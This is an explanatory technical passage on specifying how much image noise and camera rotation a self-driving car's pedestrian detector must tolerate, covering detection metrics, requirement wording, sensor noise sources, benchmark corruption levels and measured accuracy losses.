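# How much image noise and rotation a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car should tolerate

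## What a pedestrian detector does and what a tolerance requirement must state

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding the people in a camera image and marking where each of them is. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems rely on it to brake in time. Today, a pedestrian detector is usually a neural network that has learned from example images. The camera images it receives are never perfect. Electronic noise changes pixel values, and a crooked camera or a car leaning in a bend rotates the whole scene by a small angle. People hardly notice either, but whether a detector still works under these conditions has to be measured. Before that can happen, someone has to decide how much noise and rotation the detector must tolerate. That span of noise levels or angles is the detector's tolerance range.

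### From the camera to the brakes

The detector is one part of a larger system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which sensors feed a perception module that detects and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts their movement over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a trajectory, and a control layer turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Between detection and prediction, a tracker links the boxes from successive images into one person's path to estimate their speed and direction. Each stage often passes on little more than position, velocity and size. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on merging the stages, notes that designers of such systems have yet to find a practical way to stop errors from accumulating across stages. If the detector misses a person because of image noise, the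 planner receives no information about that person unless another sensor detects them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a small emergency-braking demonstrator whose parts are all open to inspection. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When its radar reports an object ahead, a short program calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and object keep their current speed and direction. If that time is under 4 seconds (about 78 metres for someone standing still, at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h), the newest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector, a network from the widely used YOLO family. If the detector reports a person, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a set of simple rules rejects implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

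A pedestrian detector can do harm by missing someone or by reporting someone who is not there. Borg and colleagues rate the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, though the driver can still brake. They rate "ghost braking", an emergency stop when no one is there, as somewhat less severe, but the driver can do almost nothing about it. In a car with no driver, there is no one to brake when the detector misses a pedestrian. Noise and rotation can cause both kinds of error, so a tolerance requirement has to forbid new false detections as well as new misses.

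Some cars no longer contain such a chain. Tesla replaced its own in 2024 with a single network that runs from camera input to vehicle controls, and Nebot and Berrio Perez see much of the industry moving the same way. But the robotaxi company Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they fell short of its safety bar, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's own large model still outputs explicit objects alongside its learned internal representations, and one reason is to allow safety checks during driving, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) points out that some end-to-end systems also learn object detection as a side task. A tolerance requirement on a detector needs boxes that somebody can inspect. If a network goes straight from pixels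 to steering, limits on noise and rotation would have to be defined by their effect on how the car drives.

### Scoring a detection

A detector returns a rectangular box and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each person it finds. A YOLO network divides the image into a grid, generates candidate boxes with scores for each cell, and discards boxes that largely duplicate a higher-scoring one. The engineer sets a confidence threshold, and boxes that score below it do not count as detections.

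Testers compare the remaining boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn around the real pedestrians. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. Most of the field still follows the protocol in *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2012). A detection matches a person if the IoU exceeds 0.5. Each person can match only one detection, and testers match the most confident detections first. They count unmatched detections as false positives and unmatched people as misses.

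Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right and 10 too low. The two boxes share 30 × 90 = 2,700 pixels and jointly cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,700 = 5,300. The IoU is 0.51, so the person counts as found. If noise pushes the detector's box 2 pixels further right, the shared area falls to 28 × 90 = 2,520, the joint area grows to 5,480, and the IoU drops to 0.46. The person now counts as missed and the box as a false positive. For the camera that Dollár and colleagues used, a person 100 pixels tall stands about 18 metres away, where 2 pixels are less than 4 centimetres, too small a shift to matter to the car. Such borderline cases seem to be uncommon, since Dollár and colleagues found that results barely depend on the exact cut-off as long as it stays below about 0.6. Still, if a test of noise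 or rotation reports only misses, its count can include people whose boxes shifted slightly as well as people the detector lost.

The miss rate is the share of pedestrians in the whole test set that the detector fails to find, so 40 misses among 500 people is a miss rate of 8%. For false alarms, testers divide the number of false alarms by the number of images, because nobody can count the places in an image where the detector correctly reports no pedestrian. Dollár and colleagues also prefer this figure for cars because the acceptable number of false alarms does not depend on how many pedestrians are present.

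Raising a detector's confidence threshold reduces false positives but increases the miss rate. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.2% of pedestrians when every box counted regardless of its confidence score, and 10.8% at a threshold of 0.75. ALFNet's miss rate rose from about 7% to about 61% with the same change. A disturbance that only lowers the scores has the same effect as a higher threshold, so two detectors with similar results on clean images could react very differently to the same noise, depending on how many of their correct boxes score just above the threshold.

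To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, researchers use the log-average miss rate (LAMR). They lower the threshold step by step, read off the miss rate *mr* at nine false-alarm rates *f* spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image, and take the geometric mean:

LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln *mr*(*f*) )

A lower LAMR is better. The leading daytime entry on the EuroCity Persons benchmark has a LAMR of 4.2% on the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out the hardest cases, and 13.9% on all pedestrians.

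LAMR is better suited to ranking detectors than to setting a safety requirement. Its most demanding point, 0.01 false positives per image, would mean a false detection every ten seconds for a detector that processes ten images a second. SMIRK's requirement is 0.001, which is outside the LAMR range. LAMR also averages over mostly distant pedestrians, although safety depends more on detecting near ones. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022), Feifel, Franke and colleagues counted 348 clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, their estimate of the braking distance at 30 km/h, and 1,269 further away in a standard test set. Across 44 trained detectors, LAMR tracked performance on the distant pedestrians closely and performance on the near ones much less closely. A rise in LAMR under noise may therefore come mostly from worse performance on distant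 pedestrians, and a steady LAMR is weak evidence that the detector still finds people close to the car.

A vehicle that needs several seconds' warning has to detect people while they are still small in the image. With the camera Dollár and colleagues used, in a car travelling at 55 km/h, a person 80 pixels tall is 1.5 seconds away and a person 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away.

All these measures treat each image separately, but a tracker can keep following a pedestrian whom the detector briefly misses. One of SMIRK's requirements allows for this. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. This allowance helps more with noise than with rotation. Noise changes from image to image, so the detector may find a person in the next image after missing them in one, whereas a tilted camera rotates every image in the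 sequence by the same angle.

### What a requirement has to contain

A detector only has to work within the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and light, in which the makers intend the vehicle to operate. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow, covering only single-lane rural roads in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, clean sensors, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h.

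Borg and colleagues also wrote robustness requirements, which state the changes in input that a detector must withstand. Under the broadest one, SMIRK's detector must perform as required in every situation the car may meet within the ODD. What the detector must tolerate therefore depends entirely on the ODD, and their summary of the ODD gives no figure for sensor noise or camera tilt. A tester could not use this requirement to decide whether a detector that breaks down at a given noise level passes or fails.

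A pedestrian detector should still recognise a pedestrian when the image gains a small amount of noise or rotates by a small angle. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues observe that robustness researchers commonly assume this, but that nobody had systematically defined which changes count as small. Their position paper proposes basing the definition on human vision, and illustrates the idea with a noise interval for one street scene and a test of the YOLOv4 detector. The form they give to a requirement works equally well for limits that come from another source.

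The form has three parts:

1. a formally defined transformation of the image;
2. a range of values for the transformation's parameters;
3. for each output of the detector, whether it is invariant or equivariant over that range.

An invariant output must stay the same when the image changes, while an equivariant output must change to match. For example, if everything in an image shifts 20 pixels to the left, each box should too, but its size and class label ("pedestrian") should stay the same. Hu and colleagues add another invariant, the set of detections as a whole, which means that every person found before must still be found and no one new may appear. The first part of the form excludes many changes that can fool a detector, such as a change of clothes, because no one can write them down as a transformation with an adjustable parameter. Noise and rotation fit, with one parameter each.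 With the numbers left blank, the two requirements might read as follows.

> *Noise.* The test adds an independent random error to every pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The errors come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. For every σ from 0 to ____, the detector shall return the same detections as for the unchanged image, each with the same class and box.

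> *Rotation.* The image is rotated about its centre by an angle θ, as happens when the camera rolls about its viewing axis. For every θ between −____° and +____°, the detector shall return the same detections, with the same classes, as for the unrotated image, except that each box shall move to where the person now appears.

Noise should not change any of the detector's outputs. Rotation should not change the class or the set of detections, but the box should be equivariant, meaning that it moves with the person in the image. The box may also have to change size, because its sides stay parallel to the image edges and a leaning figure fills a wider box than an upright one. The requirement must exempt people whom the rotation moves out of the picture.

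"The same" also needs a looser definition before anyone can test it. No detector returns exactly the same box and score for two noisy copies of a scene, so a usable definition would set a minimum IoU between the expected and actual boxes, and require only that the score stay on the same side of the threshold. Requiring exactly the same set of detections even penalises improvement. In the YOLOv4 test, adding noise made the detector find a car it had previously missed, and this counted against the detector.

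Both requirements compare the detector with itself, so a detector that finds nobody in either the clean image or the noisy one satisfies them. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) later split the idea in two. Prediction-preservation requires the same output before and after the change, and needs no annotated images. Correctness-preservation requires accuracy against the annotations to be no lower on changed images than on unchanged ones, which allows the detector to improve. Neither version sets how good the detector must be to begin with, so a tolerance requirement is only worth having alongside an ordinary performance requirement, such as a maximum miss rate on clean images.

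Stating the outcome for each output separately also shows differences between detectors that an overall score can miss. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) tested two person detectors with identical average precision, a common overall score. It rated how far each met its robustness requirements on a scale from 0 to 1. One detector scored 0.77 for locating people and 0.84 for classifying what it had located, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73.

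### Random disturbance and deliberate attack

Much of the research on small image changes concerns adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. The noise requirement above is much weaker than a requirement to resist such attacks. Sensor noise does not depend on the detector, so the detector only has to fail hardly ever over many random draws at a given σ. To resist an attacker, it would have to work for every possible pattern of a given strength. SMIRK's camera image has 360,960 pixels, so no test can try all the ways of altering it. A detector can pass thousands of random draws and still fail on a fainter pattern computed to fool it.

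The gap is much narrower for rotation, because only one angle varies and a tester can step through its range finely. An attacker who could only tilt the camera would therefore find few failures that the tests had missed. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, excludes deliberate attacks, as Borg and colleagues note. The tolerance ranges here likewise cover unintentional disturbances. Protection against attackers is a separate requirement with its own tests.

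## Image noise: its sources, its size and its effect on detection

Image noise is random error in pixel values. It makes two pictures of the same motionless street, taken a moment apart by the same camera, differ slightly at almost every pixel. Its strength depends mostly on how much light reaches the sensor, so one camera can produce a nearly clean image at noon and a grainy one at midnight. The noise requirement drafted above represents noise by a single number, σ, and treats the error in each pixel as independent of the errors in neighbouring pixels. Real camera noise differs from this description in ways that affect what σ should be.

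### From light to pixel value

A camera sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel, and each step in turning light into a pixel value adds some error. During the exposure, photons free electrons in the silicon, and each cell collects these electrons. A circuit then reads out the charge, an amplifier multiplies the signal by a factor called the gain, and a converter rounds the result to a whole number.

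Shot noise, or photon noise, occurs because photons arrive at random moments. Even under steady lighting, the number a cell catches varies from one exposure to the next. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a cell that collects N electrons on average has a standard deviation of √N electrons. No sensor design can remove this noise, but a larger cell or a wider aperture reduces it relative to the signal by collecting more light.

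Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, even in complete darkness. *A Unified Framework for Multi-Sensor HDR Video Reconstruction* (2013) treats this dark current as negligible for exposures of less than a second, which covers any driving camera. However, the current grows quickly as a sensor heats up. Read noise arises in the readout circuit and does not depend on the light. Finally, rounding to one of 256 grey levels adds an error of about 0.29 of a level (1/√12), or 0.0011 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

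*Noise-Aware Merging of High Dynamic Range Image Stacks without Camera Calibration* (2020) combines these sources in one formula. Leaving out a constant for each colour, the variance of a raw pixel value Y is

Var(Y) = g · E[Y] + g² · σ_read² + σ_adc²

Here g is the gain, E[Y] is the pixel's average value over many exposures, σ_read is the read noise in electrons, and σ_adc covers amplifier and rounding errors. The first term is shot noise, which grows with brightness. The other two terms are the same for every pixel.

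The formula is easier to use on the 0-to-1 scale. Let W be the number of electrons that takes a pixel from black to white, so that a pixel with value x has collected xW electrons. Without the small last term, its noise level is

σ = √( x/W + (σ_read/W)² )

The table applies this to a bright pixel by day and a dim pixel at night, assuming a read noise of 3 electrons. At night, the camera raises the gain until 100 electrons are recorded as white. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average signal divided by its standard deviation.

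| | Bright pixel, day | Dim pixel, night |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons that count as white (W) | 12,500 | 100 |
| Electrons collected | 10,000 | 30 |
| Shot noise (electrons) | 100 | 5.5 |
| Total noise (electrons) | 100 | 6.2 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 100 | 4.8 |
| σ on the 0-to-1 scale | 0.008 | 0.062 |
| σ in grey levels out of 255 | 2 | 16 |

A detector can find a person only if the person differs from the background. Suppose a coat reflects 20% less light than the wall behind it. By day, the difference is 2,000 electrons per pixel, against noise of 100. At night it is 6 electrons against noise of 6, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling the coat from the wall. In an even darker patch, where each pixel collects only 5 electrons, the total signal is 1.3 times the noise, and read noise exceeds shot noise.

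These night figures are realistic. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) reports that large parts of a night driving scene have a luminance of 1 to 10 candelas per square metre. With an exposure of 16 milliseconds and pixels 1 to 3 micrometres wide, a sensor captures only a few dozen photons per pixel from such areas. The daytime sky in the paper's simulations is at least 300 times as bright. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects and spreads the glare of headlights. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the exposure from 5 to 40 milliseconds, a cyclist and a motorcyclist at first became easier to see, but at 40 milliseconds glare from the headlights behind them covered a significant part of both.

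Headlights and street lamps can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas beside them, a wider range than an ordinary sensor can record in one exposure. Some automotive sensors therefore have a large and a small light detector in every pixel, and the camera uses the small one where the large one overflows. In the design that Liu and colleagues simulated, the small detector is 100 times less sensitive. If the large one overflows at 10,000 electrons, the small one has collected only about 100 when the camera switches to it, and the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 100 to about 10. A grainy band can appear in a fairly bright part of the picture, such as the edge of a headlight beam, and an average σ for the whole image would not show it.

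### What processing does to the noise

Detectors rarely receive raw sensor values, because an image processor in the camera first turns them into an ordinary colour picture. In most sensors each cell measures only one colour, so the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring cells, which spreads each cell's error to its neighbours. A tone curve then brightens the shadows. A common one raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2, which multiplies the noise by about 2.3 at a value of 0.05 and halves it at 0.8. Denoising averages similar pixels within one image or across successive images. Compression discards faint fine detail, including part of the noise.

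After these steps, the errors in neighbouring pixels are no longer independent, and σ alone understates them. Suppose the raw noise has σ = 0.08 and a simple denoiser replaces every pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. This reduces σ to 0.027, but adjacent pixels now share six of the nine values in their averages, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Averaged over an area of 12 × 12 pixels, about the size of a distant person's torso, the processed noise still has a standard deviation of 0.006. Gaussian test noise with the same σ per pixel, but independent errors, would average out to 0.002, so the processed noise is almost three times as strong at this scale.

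Denoising across successive images has the same effect over time, because an unlucky pattern of errors can persist for several images. SMIRK's allowance of one miss in five images then helps less than it does when noise is independent from image to image.

### Converting between noise scales

On a scale from 0 to 1, a noise variance of 0.01 means σ = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels out of 255. Dividing a variance in squared grey levels by 255², or 65,025, converts it to this scale. Some software takes the variance as input and some takes σ, so a tester who enters a variance of 0.01 as σ applies noise with a tenth of the intended σ.

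Robustness researchers usually quote a severity level from 1 to 5 instead. The convention comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 kinds of corruption, including three kinds of noise, to a standard set of photographs for image classification. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted the corruptions for detection datasets. *ConwayNet* (2026) lists Gaussian noise as σ = 0.08 at level 1 and σ = 0.38 at level 5.

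Other benchmarks use the same five numbers for different amounts of noise. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, the noise ranges from 8 to 40 grey levels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each severity level changes the images in COCO, a standard detection dataset, for both the common corruptions and a set of distortions from image-quality research. It reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which on the 0-to-1 scale equals −20 · log₁₀ of the root-mean-square error, so its figures can be converted to an approximate σ.

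| Level | Common corruptions: σ | Variance | Grey levels | Approximate σ after clipping | *COD10K-C*: σ | Image-quality set: approximate σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 20 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 31 | 0.112 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 46 | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.0676 | 66 | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.1444 | 97 | 0.294 | 0.157 | 0.094 |

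The actual error is smaller than the nominal σ because pixel values are clipped at black and white. At level 5, clipping reduces the error by almost a quarter. The strongest noise in the image-quality set is weaker than level 2 of the common corruptions, so "robust up to severity 3" is meaningless without the name of the benchmark. It is safer to state a requirement in terms of σ.

The common corruptions set the strength of shot noise by W in the formula above, the average photon count for a white pixel. W is 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 at levels 1 to 5, so level 1 resembles the raw night exposures that Liu and colleagues describe. Impulse noise turns some pixel values fully black or fully white, as defective cells might, and the share affected rises from 3% at level 1 to 27% at level 5.

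Resizing an image also changes σ. Shrinking an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide by averaging 3 × 3 blocks reduces the σ of independent noise from 0.08 to 0.027, but it also shrinks a pedestrian from 30 pixels tall to 10. Many detectors resize their input, so anyone setting a limit on σ has to state whether it applies before or after resizing.

### How much noise real cameras produce

IEEE's *Standard for Automotive System Image Quality* gives car makers and their suppliers a common way to measure camera noise, flare, dynamic range and other properties. It came out in March 2025, according to *IEEE-2020*, a page by Image Engineering, a test laboratory whose engineers contributed to the standard. The standard also covers the contrast signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average contrast between two surfaces with its random variation. This ratio is more relevant to a pedestrian detector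 than σ alone, because noise with the same σ can hide a dark coat against a dark hedge but leave a white shirt clearly visible. The scope IEEE gives for the standard includes test methods but no maximum noise level, so an engineer can use it to measure noise but not to set a limit.

Published measurements from production car cameras are harder to find. In *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020) warn that noise can dominate the image in low light. They also developed a way to measure how electrical interference on a camera's power lines adds to this noise, which the formula above leaves out.

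Processed daytime video can contain very little noise. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, estimated the noise in 200 colour frames and 200 infrared frames of surveillance footage of birds and drones. The median was 0.30 grey levels (σ = 0.0012) for colour and 0.64 (σ = 0.0025) for infrared. The mildest Gaussian noise in their benchmark, at 5 grey levels, was about 17 times the colour median and 8 times the infrared median. The colour median is barely above the error from rounding to whole grey levels, which suggests that processing had removed nearly all the sensor's noise. Their estimator can also mistake fine scene detail for noise, so the true values may be even lower. However, this footage gives little indication of how noisy a car camera's images would be on an unlit road.

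The common corruptions look severe compared with these numbers. The dim night pixel in the example above has σ = 0.062 before denoising, which is below level 1. Raw noise can be stronger at higher gain. If 30 electrons counted as white, a mid-grey pixel would reach σ = 0.16, close to level 3. The amount of noise left after denoising depends on the camera.

An engineer can measure the noise by subtracting two images of a motionless scene. This cancels everything that stays the same and leaves only noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference divided by √2. Repeating this at every gain setting, at the camera's operating temperatures, and separately for dark and bright areas gives the range of noise in the detector's input. The measurement has to use images processed in the same way as those the detector receives.

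### How noise disrupts a detector

Most YOLO detectors use convolutional networks, whose first layers pass small filters over the image. Many of these filters respond to edges. A simple one subtracts the average of three pixels on the right from the average of three on the left. At an edge where the brightness changes by 0.05, such as dark trousers against a slightly lighter road, it returns 0.05. If σ is 0.08, noise alone gives its output a standard deviation of about 0.065, so the filter responds to plain road about as strongly as to the edge of a leg. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation in the Dark* (2024) describes the same effect in night images, where heavy noise "makes fake textures".

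Later layers combine many such responses, which averages out some of the error. Between layers, most networks set negative responses to zero or close to it. In a plain area, this keeps the positive half of the noise and removes the negative half, so the average response rises above its level in the clean training images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that mild corruption mainly affects the early layers, while severe corruption carries through to the later ones, which represent whole objects.

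A transformer instead cuts the image, or a map of features from earlier convolutional layers, into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then combines information from different patches according to how similar their lists are. Noise changes the lists and therefore which patches influence each other. A large pedestrian spans many patches, so the transformer can combine evidence across them, but a pedestrian 30 pixels tall covers only about two patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

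Noise also destroys fine detail, which networks tend to rely on, before it destroys large shapes. This is because independent noise is equally strong at every scale of detail, while most of the contrast in a street scene is in large shapes. *Toward robust pedestrian detection with data augmentation* attributes part of neural networks' fragility to their use of fine, high-frequency patterns that happen to work on the training images.

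A short calculation shows why distant people are the first to go. Suppose a program had a person's exact outline and only had to decide whether someone was there. It could combine all n pixels that the person covers, for a signal-to-noise ratio of

C · √n / σ

where C is the difference in pixel value between the person and the background. Let C = 0.05 and σ = 0.08. For the camera that Dollár and colleagues used, a person about 18 metres away covers 40 × 100 pixels, which gives a ratio of 40. Someone about 60 metres away covers 12 × 30 pixels, and the ratio is 12. Both are comfortable. But a real detector has no outline in advance and has to recognise a person partly from details such as the head and legs. The nearer person's head is about 13 pixels across, with a ratio of 8, and the distant one's about 4 pixels, with a ratio of 2.5. Halving the contrast has the same effect as doubling the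 noise, so a distant person in dark clothes at dusk is at a disadvantage on every term of the formula.

When noise pushes a person's score below the threshold, the output contains no sign of the error. Becker and colleagues point out that a detector given a badly degraded image may return no boxes, with high confidence that nothing is there. A separate image-quality monitor can help.

### Measured losses

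Early studies established that detectors are fragile but provide little evidence about noise in particular. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, tested several person detectors on degraded images and found cases where barely perceptible changes made performance collapse. A blog post announcing the work, *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), shows people in blurred or hazy images whom one detector would still have found only at a far lower threshold. That threshold would have produced 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image.

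The year after, Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Its average precision fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones, about a third of the original. On PASCAL VOC, whose pictures are simpler, it kept 60% of its clean-image score (by a more lenient version of the metric), and they link the difference to the many small objects in Cityscapes. These figures average over 15 corruptions, including snow, fog and blur, at all five severity levels, so they don't isolate the effect of camera noise. They also found that the size of a pixel error is a poor guide to its harm. Fog changes pixel values greatly but leaves local structure intact, while impulse noise alters few pixels but does drastic damage. A limit on Gaussian σ therefore does not carry over to impulse noise with the same root-mean-square error.

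*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection* (2026) gives the most specific recent figures for people. It covers five medium-sized detectors, YOLOv8 to YOLOv12, trained on clean images and tested with Gaussian noise of up to 30 grey levels (σ = 0.12, level 2 of the common corruptions). Losses were moderate. For YOLOv8, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 89.9% to 86.8%. On a stricter score, which averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95, it fell from 66.1% to 60.5%, so the noise made the boxes less accurate as well as fewer.

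YOLOv10 found 84.7% of people in clean images and 80.6% at the highest noise level, so its miss rate rose by about a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.4%. The share of detections that were correct changed much less, so noise of this strength mainly causes misses rather than false detections. In one example picture, most detectors found both people at low noise, with scores of about 0.80 to 0.92. At noise of 20 to 30 grey levels, several found only one person, and scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.60, so a car with a threshold of 0.75 would have ignored the remaining detections.

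A safety engineer cannot assume that losses would be this modest on the road. The dataset has 1,339 images, about 200 of them for testing, and mixes ordinary photographs of people with statues, mannequins and robots. It is not a driving dataset, and the study does not break down its results by the person's size or distance. Detection of distant pedestrians, who are most at risk according to the calculation above, could fall much faster than the average as noise increases.

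Newer detectors also lose accuracy in tests on general objects. Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on degraded COCO images. The common corruptions generally reduced YOLOv10's accuracy more than the image-quality distortions did at the same nominal level, as the table of noise levels suggests. In their related test with mixed corruptions, accuracy fell steadily with severity for every detector tested, so changing the architecture does not eliminate the problem.

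The highest noise levels are of little use for setting a limit, because a detector can't reasonably be required to find a pedestrian the image no longer shows. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a network that classifies whole images, and found a visible loss of accuracy from level 3 for Gaussian noise and from level 4 for shot noise. It left level 5 out of its main tests because the corruption often hid the object completely.

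The effect of added noise also depends on the quality of the original image. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a study of detection in infrared images, noise did more harm on a dataset whose original images were already poor. The variances of independent noise sources add, so a night image with σ = 0.06 that receives test noise of σ = 0.08 ends up at √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. The requirement drafted above limits only the noise that the tester adds, so two laboratories can apply the same σ and run tests of different difficulty unless it also limits the noise in the original images.

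### Synthetic noise as a stand-in for real noise

Nearly all of these results come from tests that add Gaussian noise to finished images. Such noise is easy to generate, reproduce and specify in a requirement. Unlike this added noise, real noise varies with brightness, forms blotches after processing, and sometimes includes more extreme errors. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation in the Dark* uses noise measurements from real cameras and draws the read noise from either a normal distribution or a Tukey lambda distribution, which can produce large outliers more often.

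Evidence that success on synthetic corruptions carries over to the road is mixed. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime driving images and tested it on real night images, where average precision fell from 30.0 to 21.5. Adding artificially restyled copies of the training images raised the night score to 22.5, a gain of less than 5%. The same method had raised the score on corrupted Cityscapes images from 12.2 to 17.2, a gain of 41%. They conclude that robustness to synthetic and to natural disturbances is connected, and scores improved in every natural condition they tested. But the much smaller gain on night images is weak support for using a synthetic score to predict performance at night. The comparison is also loose, because the two tests used different datasets and a night image combines noise with low contrast, glare and motion blur.

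A more faithful simulation adds noise before the camera processes the image instead of after. Liu and colleagues start from the physical light in a scene and calculate what passes through the lens, how many electrons each pixel collects, and what the sensor records. Earlier laboratory experiments had validated their sensor model. If a tester then runs the simulated sensor data through the camera's own denoising and compression, the noise varies with brightness and forms blotches as it does in the camera's real images. This method requires a detailed model of one particular camera, and a single σ can no longer describe the noise.

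None of these studies compares real and Gaussian noise of equal strength on the same pedestrians. A laboratory could do so by photographing a few mannequins at different distances in dim light with a fixed camera. The average of 100 images of the motionless scene has only a tenth of the random noise in a single image, so it can serve as the clean reference. The laboratory would then make synthetic images by adding Gaussian noise to the reference, at the σ measured in the single images. If the detector misses equally many mannequins in the real and synthetic images, the engineer can keep the simple Gaussian requirement for that camera. If it misses more in the real images, the σ at which it passes the Gaussian test overstates the sensor noise it can tolerate on the road.

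## Rotation: its sources, its geometry and its effect on detection

Rotation moves everything in the picture but, unlike noise, barely changes pixel values. When the camera rolls about its viewing axis, the picture turns about its centre. When it pitches (nods), the picture slides up or down, and when it yaws (turns to one side), the picture slides sideways. The rotation requirement drafted above covers only roll. Pitch and yaw rarely stop a detector from finding a person, but they can make the car badly misjudge where the person is.

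People also lean when the camera is level, for example when they run or push a pram uphill. A leaning person looks much like a person in a rolled image, but the kerbs and horizon stay level and the lamp posts stay upright. The surroundings therefore show how the camera is tilted. *Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2021) estimates roll from the tilt of the horizon, and pitch from the vertical movement of the vanishing point, where parallel lane markings seem to meet. Rotating whole test images simulates a rolled camera, but it does not show that a detector can find a leaning person in a level street. Testing that requires separate images of leaning people.

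### How far a camera rotates in practice

A standing person is vertical whatever the slope of the road, so the roll a detector must tolerate is the sum of the camera's tilt on the car, the car body's tilt on its wheels and the road's sideways slope. Distance estimates depend instead on the camera's pitch relative to the road between the car and the person, so a steady hill does not affect them if the car and the person are both on it.

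Some rotation error is present before the car moves. FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* describes a 2016 Honda Civic used in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Its lane-departure warning went off while the car seemed to be in the middle of its lane. The camera misalignments were only 0.4° to the left and 0.6° to the right. At 0.6°, the camera misplaced the lane by as much as 27 inches (69 cm), the sideways shift this angle produces at about 65 metres. *MambaFusion* (2026), a paper on combining cameras with lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), treats 0.5° as a realistic amount of drift in cars on the road, caused by heat, vibration and stress on the mounting.

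Repairs can also disturb the camera. IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* notes that replacing a windscreen, for example, can make recalibration necessary. It also reports that Subaru's and Honda's crash-avoidance systems reduced insurance claims by about as much in cars more than five years old as in newer ones, which is a reason not to assume that cameras drift steadily with age. Drifts of a few tenths of a degree could still be common if the systems prevent most crashes despite them.

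Other rotations change from trip to trip or from moment to moment. Luggage that lowers the rear axle by 4 cm tips a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase back by 0.85°. *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* (2021) recorded the suspension height on all sides of a car. The left and right sides moved in opposite directions during a slalom, and so did the front and rear during braking and acceleration. If one side drops by 2 cm and the other rises by 2 cm, a car with 1.6 m between its left and right wheels rolls by 1.4°. The road can also tilt the car sideways, by 1.1° on a 2% drainage slope and by 3.4° on a bend banked at 6%.

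Measurements from ordinary driving are similar. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Accurate Ground Plane Normal Estimation from Ego-Motion*, fitted a plane to the road surface in lidar scans from ten drives in KITTI, a German driving dataset, and compared it with the camera's fixed calibration. On average, the calibration was off by 1.15° in pitch and 0.98° in roll. The roll average may be unreliable, because the paper gives one drive's roll error as 0.92° in one place and about 3.5° in another. Both averages are relative to the road, so they exclude the road's own sideways slope, which adds to the roll of pedestrians in the image.

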